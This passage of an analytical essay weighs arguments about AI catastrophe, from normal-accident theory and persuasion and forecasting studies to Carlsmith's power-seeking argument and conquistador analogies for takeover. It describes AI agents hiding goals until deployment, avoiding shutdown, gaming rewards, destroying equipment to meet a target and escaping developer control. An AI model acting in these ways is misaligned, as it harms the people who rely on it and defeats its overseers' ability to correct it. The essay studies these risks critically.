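Accidents of this kind require both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can only infer from the behaviour of the whole. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so trouble spreads from one to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the state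 of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. No single fault was very serious, and the operators' decisions made some sense given their instruments.

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can go unresolved for a month without shutting down the others. People can manage a tightly coupled system such as a dam because they understand how it fails.

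The legal scholar Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems have both properties, perhaps more so than reactors. Nobody can fully predict or explain what a large neural network will do, and systems that trade shares or defend computer networks act too fast for a person to intervene. Maas expected two familiar remedies to fall short. A human supervisor may start approving whatever the machine proposes, as happened in the 2003 Iraq war, when operators of semi-autonomous Patriot air defences authorised attacks on friendly aircraft. Each added safeguard is also another part that can fail unnoticed or interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody foresaw.

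The second point conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to use fail-safes, backup components and circuit breakers. Each side could be right about particular systems. Settling the general question would require comparing the number of accidents safeguards cause with the number they prevent, and neither work attempts this.

Maas also doubted that people would learn much from near misses, which helped make cars safer, because with an opaque system it may be unclear what a near miss looks like. He allowed for exceptions. A biased algorithm that advises judges on sentencing does real harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to notice. In hospitals and transport, everyone involved wants the equipment to work and has reason to share lessons. Neither condition holds on a battlefield, where he feared that rival systems might set each other off in a "flash war", much as automated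 trading has caused sudden market crashes.

Maas called such accidents inevitable, but inevitable accidents can still be very rare. Perrow's theory helps identify which systems could fail badly, but it does not predict how often they will. Maas named aviation, alongside nuclear power, as a textbook case of a technology prone to normal accidents, yet airlines have become much safer.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists risk factors that overlap with Perrow's, including complexity and speed, and adds competitive pressure, poorly trained users and the use of one model in many places. It illustrates the last with a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis. The company sends every car a software update that makes it brake when it sees a human face close by. Buses in several cities then start carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and the taxis brake for the singer's face,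 causing thousands of collisions.

In a grimmer invented scenario, an American missile defence system that can fire without human approval mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches and sends up interceptors. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Everyone involved wants to avoid a war, and the software has no aims that conflict with theirs. Arnold and Toner don't estimate how likely the scenario is, but it shows that someone can reject the hostile-agent model completely and still think that AI might kill millions of people.

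Another of their scenarios is harder to call an accident. A chip factory sets its new control software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software runs thousands of simulations, then overheats the six machines that print the chips, each worth over $100 million. With no chips to pack, the packaging line can have no outages. The managers did not intend this, so in everyday speech it is an accident. Yet the software did the damage as a means of meeting its target, which makes it similar to a hostile agent, though on a small scale and with harm only to property. Arnold and Toner hope that testing will catch most such failures, but do not expect it to catch them all.

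### Testing the essay's predictions

Unlike many writers on AI risk, Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought trained people were already close to the best possible performance in both areas.

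Much of their confidence about control depends on AI predicting events no better than its overseers and being unable to talk them into foolish acts. A system with those limits is much easier to contain.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations, in which AI models competed with people to change the minds of paid volunteers. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

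| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Next, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion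 about as strongly as accurate ones did.

These experiments tested opinions, and people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. The fourth experiment tested something closer to the prediction. Volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

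Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this kind of test in advance. In their essay, they discuss an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they point out that people often give to charity of their own accord. The sum here was only £1, so their prediction survives as worded. Nobody in these experiments gave away a password or signed a ruinous contract. The AI's influence on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. When researchers made a new donation offer about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they found no lasting effect from either.

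This evidence weakens the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. If experienced fundraisers were already near the limit of what persuasion can do, an AI should not have tripled their effect. Narayanan and Kapoor did say they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing is arguably another. But an AI trying to talk its way past a security guard could have the same speed advantage. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the results may not carry over to speech, or to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

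The evidence against the prediction about forecasting is stronger. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, announced that its professional forecasters still beat AI models, but projected that the models would overtake them by the middle of 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", the best human forecasters, on its own set of questions. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

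The Cup does not match the prediction exactly. Its questions ranged well beyond geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists questions on data-centre restrictions, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent crude. Luck helps anyone who wins against hundreds of entrants, and the result does not compare AI with an organised team. Even a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies wrote, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that tournament results like these are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He added that the July finding of AI drawing level with humans meant only that the two were statistically indistinguishable.

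If people are already near the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction implies, AI should draw level with them and then stop improving. But AI would also draw level if it were passing through the human level on its way up. The prediction narrowly holds for now. The next year or two of results should show which is happening, and a clear and growing AI lead on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction.

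Conditional forecasting questions may matter more for the hostile-agent model than ordinary ones, because an agent choosing its actions needs to know what would happen if it took each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts still thought the systems were weaker than the best humans on these questions, but expected gradual improvement.

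### What the authors have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, for readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan later included existential threats among the things "valid" to worry about, in the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He still thought that the many bottlenecks between a more capable AI and its effects on the world, good or bad, would spread those effects over decades.

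In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their developers' control. AI safety researchers mostly treated the incidents as alignment failures, while security specialists mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter that September, that both alignment and security failed. They hold that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that AI companies should be legally liable for what their agents do.

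They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with more capable agents, but only if companies and governments invest enough in it. In 2025 they expected better control to come mainly from market forces, reasoning that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Market forces have evidently done less than they hoped, because in 2026 they describe AI companies as working in a "move fast and break things" spirit and want standards for how those companies run themselves.

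The break-in poses another problem for the original argument. The 2025 essay held that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and much less from development, and it relied on flawed systems being caught in minor roles before anyone trusted them with major ones. But OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they did not yet have even a minor role.

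## Why expect a capable AI to have goals that set it against people?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice a flawed system and correct it before it gains much power. The main argument for the hostile-agent model is about why a capable AI might work to prevent that correction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people containing it.

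The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will build capable agents, because agents do useful work.
2. Training will not fix those agents' goals exactly.
3. Most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People will resist an agent that does these things against their wishes.
5. A capable agent will foresee the resistance, and may hide its aims until resistance is too late.

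For a catastrophe to follow, the agent must also win. (Opposed goals need not even lead to a fight, since the two sides might bargain.)

The third premise is the oldest part of the argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: survival, unchanged goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He suggested, with many hedges, that the "default outcome" of creating a machine far more intelligent than people is existential catastrophe.

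Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most forceful recent case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI built with anything like present methods would acquire goals nobody chose, and that people would lose the conflict that followed. They hedge much less than Bostrom. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's 2023 remark that everyone's death is "the obvious thing that would happen".

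### How training can produce the wrong goals

The first premise needs less defence than it did in 2021, because companies now sell AI agents. The second premise depends on two known faults in training.

Developers may reward the wrong thing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An agent may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, as the coin-collecting agent did. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

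Thorstad accepts these cases but thinks they show too little. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. None of the known examples is that severe, and many involve very simple systems. He expects goals to go wrong less often as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

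The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad also gave this goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and asked whether it would do the same. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

The answer is decent evidence against the older examples, in which a machine takes its instructions too literally. It provides little evidence about motive, because a system can know what people value without sharing those values. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

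### Why different goals can favour the same means

A small example shows how instrumental convergence works. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between outcomes B, C and D. To an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent accepts shutdown only if its favourite is A, so there is a 75% chance that it avoids shutdown, even though it places no value on survival itself. If staying on let it choose among 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

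Gallow gets a similar result for an agent that can take today's prize and stop, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. But he shows that the tendency is towards having more choices, not towards surviving. Suppose that in the first example chance picks between B, C and D if the agent stays on. The agent now compares A with the average of B, C and D, and on Gallow's assumptions its goals are just as likely to favour shutdown as to oppose it.

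His own example is Russian roulette. An agent can decline to play, which ends the game safely, or pull the trigger and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more possible choices, so an agent with randomly drawn goals will usually prefer it, other things being equal.

Gallow finds that even agents with random goals lean towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping their goals, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or better cognition. He also warns that an action may be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

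### Trained goals are not random draws

Developers train an AI for a task, so it seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things a mind could want. Gallow calls this a fair concern about treating an AI's goals as random, but sets it aside because he thinks the case for catastrophe is weak even if they are. In a discussion of a draft, he invited anyone who disliked his way of assigning probabilities to goals to propose an alternative. That's a reasonable challenge, but his own method has an obvious flaw. It treats how much an agent values one outcome as independent of how much it values any other, when an agent that likes one outcome will probably like a very similar one too.

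The best reply to the objection is in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He uses the random draw to represent an observer's ignorance about an agent's goals, so it doesn't have to describe how training works. If seeking power would serve most possible goals, it is a default that training has to remove, and developers need to be confident it is gone before they release the agent. The dispute is then about how reliable training is, and Tarsney isn't sure this will be a hard problem.

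Tarsney also makes the link between power and goals more exact. In his framework, a position is worth as much to an agent as the best prospect it can choose from there. A position that offers every prospect another does, and some extra ones, is therefore at least as good whatever the agent's goals. But in most real choices, neither position offers everything the other does. If one leads to B or C and the other to D or E, the better one depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options, so in many situations the theory makes no prediction.

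The argument that agents with almost any goal will seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite, whatever that is. An exception is an agent that cares how it reaches an outcome. If it objects to overpowering people, seizing power puts its favourite outcome out of reach. Developers try to train such objections into their models, so this argument also depends on how well training works.

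### Useful to have, but worth taking?

Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try, because it would take too much of his time and might well fail. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

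Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad would like more money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Carlsmith had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People often don't seek power because it is hard to get and others would punish them for trying. A much more capable agent might be able to get it with little effort or risk.

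In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, asks how easy it would be for an AI to take over. She says that she would like some good romance and that taking over the universe might help, but it would be so hard that the idea is laughable. She agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an AI. Whether it would be easy enough to be the AI's best plan is an empirical question that nobody has answered. Even if it were easy, that wouldn't be enough reason for an agent with Thorstad's scruples to do it.

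An agent might also have bad goals and never think of seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly cuts off one town during certain storms, but doesn't try to gain computing power or stop engineers from overruling it. He thinks training might produce such agents, because developers will penalise any grab for power that they see. But this seems to him "a delicate dance", because a strategically aware agent would have to understand that more power would help and still consistently leave power-seeking out of its plans.

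### The argument for concealment

Developers can only penalise what they see. Suppose an agent has a goal that its developers would remove if they knew about it. They will retrain the agent if it reveals the goal, but if it behaves as they wish, they will release it with the goal intact and probably give it more access. The unwanted goal therefore gives the agent a reason to behave well.

By the same reasoning, an agent may do better to wait even after release. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success if it acts today. If it waits a year, the chance rises to 50%, but there is a 20% risk that someone discovers its aims first, so waiting gives it a 40% chance overall. Carlsmith suggests that an agent with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, until something, such as disruption caused by other AI systems, gave it more reason to act than to wait.

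Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific behaviour and doesn't know how common it would be. The agent has to care about results far enough ahead, gain enough from being in use, and escape detection by people who are looking for deception. Grace doubts that many systems will care about results that far ahead. A player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve her chess. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI systems that do. A reader of her essay replied that an AI could do far more in a year than people can, so even short-term goals might leave it time to do great damage.

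The argument also assumes that an agent would try to keep its goals. Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds this one the most plausible. In a simplified version of Gallow's example, an agent can keep its goals and then choose between two outcomes, or change its goals and get a third. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one it currently likes best, it keeps its goals two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues instead that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, concealment requires only that some capable agents try to preserve their goals.

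### Carlsmith's 5%

Most writers on this argument leave its probability vague. Carlsmith, who was working at the funder Open Philanthropy, split it into six premises about the years up to 2070 and put a number on each:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
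| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that do not but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

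His doubts explain the lower figures. On the third premise, he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems, and that strong selection against visible power-seeking might work well. On the fourth, he expected smaller failures to give warning first. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

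Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for cases that his premises miss. He was unsure of all the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Such calculations can go wrong through what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so a longer list tends to produce a lower answer. Someone who never goes above 90% can get at most 53% from six premises and 28% from twelve. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the usual safeguards have failed badly, and a forecaster who forgets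 this will set the probability of the fifth premise too low.

The conclusion could also be true when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his total a lower bound. To check for the other biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance because he already knew his first answer. His better point is that using fewer premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

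Even without either bias, small changes to the inputs can change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the total from 5% to 12%. Two people who disagree only slightly about each premise could therefore reach very different estimates of the danger. The calculation is most useful for finding which premises people disagree about.

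### Grace's counterarguments

Some of Grace's other objections challenge the assumptions behind all these numbers. One is that AI systems may be only weakly goal-directed. A perfect maximiser of some quantity would have reason to control everything that affects that quantity, but no physical system is a perfect maximiser. A household robot could tidy reliably by following a huge set of fixed responses, without searching for strange new ways to do it. An AI might likewise behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes strategic plans and sales forecasts but never considers manipulating everybody's brains. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

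A reader replied that competition would favour stronger agents, because an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Grace had partly anticipated this. If stronger agents have harmful side effects, their users will want something milder, though probably still with more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only systems that plan with a good model of the world, not perfect maximisers. But the milder the planner, the less confidently anyone can predict that it will seek power. The spread of commercial agents since 2022 is evidence of demand for systems that plan, but not of demand for systems that pursue a goal regardless of the harm.

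Grace next objects that small differences in values may not be deadly. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one shaped by other people. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, since leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but machine learning systems trained on many faces almost never do.

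Another reader answered that values can't be seen the way faces can. An AI has to infer them from behaviour, which includes mistakes and bad conduct, and the result is much harder to check. Grace herself raises a more serious exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything. Her reassurance therefore applies only to errors in learning, and it is no stronger than the case that an AI won't conceal its real values.

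She also doubts that intelligence brings enough power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might contribute a lot to one research project without outdoing society as a whole. It would also start with no property, votes or wages, and face people who had their own tools and good reason to distrust it.

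Grace concedes much of the reply. AI systems can read most of what people have written, and she guesses that they will coordinate better than people do, so they may be in an even stronger position than a comparison of intelligence alone would suggest. Whether they can take over the world depends on how much thinking they do in total. Slightly more than one von Neumann's worth probably isn't enough, but a million civilisations' worth probably is. An agent that is willing to steal also doesn't need a salary. Her objection is strong against a sudden takeover by a single system, but much weaker against a gradual takeover by many.

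Finally, Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, seek power, and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. An obvious reply, which is roughly Carlsmith's point, is that corporations are made of people, who limit what a corporation can do and sometimes refuse to do it. Grace answers that the argument should then include this point and show that nothing similar will restrain AI. She came to think the risk was a reasonable concern, but saw no way to conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

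### Motive and capability

Of the five premises at the start, the second and third concern motive, meaning what an agent would pursue and why that would conflict with what people want. The first concerns capability and developers' reasons for building agents, and the fourth concerns people. The fifth depends on both motive and capability, because an agent must be able to deceive its overseers and must care enough about the future to wait.

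The third and fourth of Carlsmith's six premises are mainly about motive, and his 2021 figures for them multiply to 26%. The first and fifth are mainly about capability, and his figures for them also multiply to 26%. The second concerns developers' incentives, and the sixth concerns how bad the result would be. His doubts about whether AI would turn against people therefore lowered his total exactly as much as his doubts about whether it could succeed.

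More capable models are a reason to raise the first and fifth figures. They aren't direct evidence for raising the third or fourth, but they make both harder to check, since a more capable agent would be better at hiding what it wants.

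## What do past conflicts between unequal groups show?

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, and he gave it a 40% chance. One reason to doubt it is that such systems would start with a tiny share of the world's wealth and weapons. But in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small group can quickly conquer a much larger one with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better". He was responding to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined.

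Kokotajlo's evidence is three campaigns by Spanish and Portuguese adventurers in the early sixteenth century. Crawford had this sort of conquest in mind when he compared AI to a more advanced culture. Kokotajlo isn't a historian, and he wrote the essay after reading little more than encyclopedia articles. He later read several histories of the period and concluded that his argument still held. Historians' accounts support his outline of events but not every lesson he draws from them.

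### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, by Kokotajlo's count. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city, and Cortés eventually took him hostage.

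In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and took over his troops. But Tenochtitlan then rose against the Spaniards, and on the night of 30 June they fought their way out with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never absorbed, and came back the next year with a huge allied army. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521 after what Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* calls a "brutal 75-day siege".

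Kokotajlo writes that Cortés had earlier ruled the city through the captive emperor, Moctezuma. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), pointing out that some 500 Spaniards were living among a quarter of a million people and depended on them for food. She thinks the arrest probably came only in April 1520, when Narváez had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. Cortés also had a legal motive to claim earlier control. The Spanish king could annex only territory that submitted voluntarily or fell in a just war, so it helped Cortés to say that Moctezuma had sworn loyalty before his people rebelled. If Townsend is right, Cortés partly invented one of the most impressive feats of cunning in Kokotajlo's essay.

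Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. Atahualpa, who had won the war, agreed to meet the Spaniards. He had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom for him, and executed him anyway in 1533. The Spaniards then made alliances with local peoples and took the capital, Cuzco, the same year. But Manco Inca, whom they had used as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and the Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572, according to Kokotajlo.

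Afonso de Albuquerque faced opponents with better weapons. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles the other side had more cannons. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Without Aden he could not close the Red Sea to his rivals, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513. His victories were still extraordinary for so few men, though he wanted harbours and never tried to conquer the empires behind them.

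### How modest was the advantage?

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these victories. Suppose Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons, left them all of those weapons and sailed away. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

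Townsend gives technology much more of the credit. Native archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows seldom pierced metal armour, while Spanish bolts and bullets went straight through cotton armour. Three Spanish horsemen could turn a losing fight into a rout. Cortés went several weeks and many battles into his final campaign before he lost a man. The Spaniards were close to unbeatable on open ground but vulnerable in narrow places, and on at least two occasions ambushes in gorges killed more than forty of them.

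She thinks the ships mattered even more than the weapons. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more in early 1521. By the end of April, Cortés could parade about 900 soldiers, 86 of them mounted, and 18 guns. The 500 local warriors in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would have had nobody to send them more powder, so their failure wouldn't show that Cortés was the better strategist.

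If the technological gap was as wide as Townsend believes, Mexico is poor evidence for what a modest lead can do. Albuquerque's campaigns are better evidence, since the two sides' weapons were much more alike. But the Portuguese had better ships, and a war over harbours depended on ships. A small overall lead can evidently be enough when it includes a large lead in whatever decides the contest. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might not need new physical technology if it had better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda.

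Townsend's account also helps show where the comparison with AI fits badly. Moctezuma could not stop ships from leaving Spain or Cuba, but people own the data centres an AI would need for reinforcements. On the other hand, Moctezuma's advisers searched their records for mentions of the strangers and found almost nothing, while educated Europeans had been reading printed reports about the Americas for years. An AI trained on much of what people have written would know its opponents far better than Cortés knew his. People can study the AI too, though this would be harder if the system concealed its aims.

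### What smallpox did

Several readers thought Kokotajlo had neglected the main cause, disease. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic. One critic argued that these diseases destroyed the Aztec and Inca states, and that European weapons and strategy had relatively little to do with it.

Kokotajlo replied that the defenders would still have far outnumbered the invaders after losing 90% of their people. If his original lesson was that a small force could take a region 10,000 times its size, the corrected lesson was that it could take one 1,000 times its size in a period of chaos. The critic answered that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength. Commanders die, nobody brings in the harvest, and the survivors may be unable to act together. If such a loss cut the defenders' effective strength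 by 99.9%, the invaders would face an opponent only ten times as strong as themselves, and their victory would be much less surprising.

But the 90% figure covers a whole century. Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* puts the native population at about 22 million in 1519 and 2 million by the century's end, after a series of epidemics. Only the first had struck when Tenochtitlan fell. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, examined the surviving accounts of that outbreak, including those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He rejected another historian's claim that it was mild and concluded that it killed a much larger share of people than smallpox did in Europe, but less than half.

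Smallpox came ashore with Narváez's expedition in April or May 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By then the Aztecs had already driven the Spaniards out and Tlaxcala had taken them in, so the disease can't explain how Cortés got that far. It probably helped him a great deal afterwards. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled the Spaniards, after he had ruled for only 80 days, along with many leaders and veteran soldiers. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns to secure their obedience. Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to, and Cortés won the towns over one by one, often through diplomacy. The epidemic also hurt Cortés's side, killing Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stay loyal to the Spaniards after their defeat.

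Kokotajlo is right that the defenders still outnumbered the invaders, but as his critic argues, disease can do more damage to a government than the death toll suggests. The critic's case is stronger for Peru, where an epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro came. The resulting war over the succession gave Pizarro his opening, while Albuquerque had no such help. Kokotajlo at one point limited his thesis to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after further reading. He should have kept it for the two American cases, since both empires were in political disarray when the decisive campaigns began.

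He also proposed a test. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans in the fourteenth century, so if disease was the main cause of conquest in the Americas, small bands of outsiders should have seized European kingdoms too. He predicted that this had mostly not happened. Even if he is right, the test is weaker than it looks, because the plague also struck Europe's neighbours, so no outsiders had the immunity to take advantage.

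### The allies who did most of the fighting

Historians now stress the role of native allies in the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Restall (2021) writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the force that besieged the city. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and most had been subjects of the empire they were attacking. Kirkus Reviews reports Restall's estimate that there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard, and that together they outnumbered the defenders by four or five to one. Publishers Weekly's review of his earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

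Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that earlier historians had already debunked much of what Restall was attacking. Kokotajlo also mentions the allies, and estimates that 80,000 to 200,000 of them fought 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies may have been about equal in size on his figures, while on Restall's the defenders were outnumbered. On either set of figures, a thousand men beat the empire only as part of a large coalition, and the puzzle is how they came to dominate that coalition.

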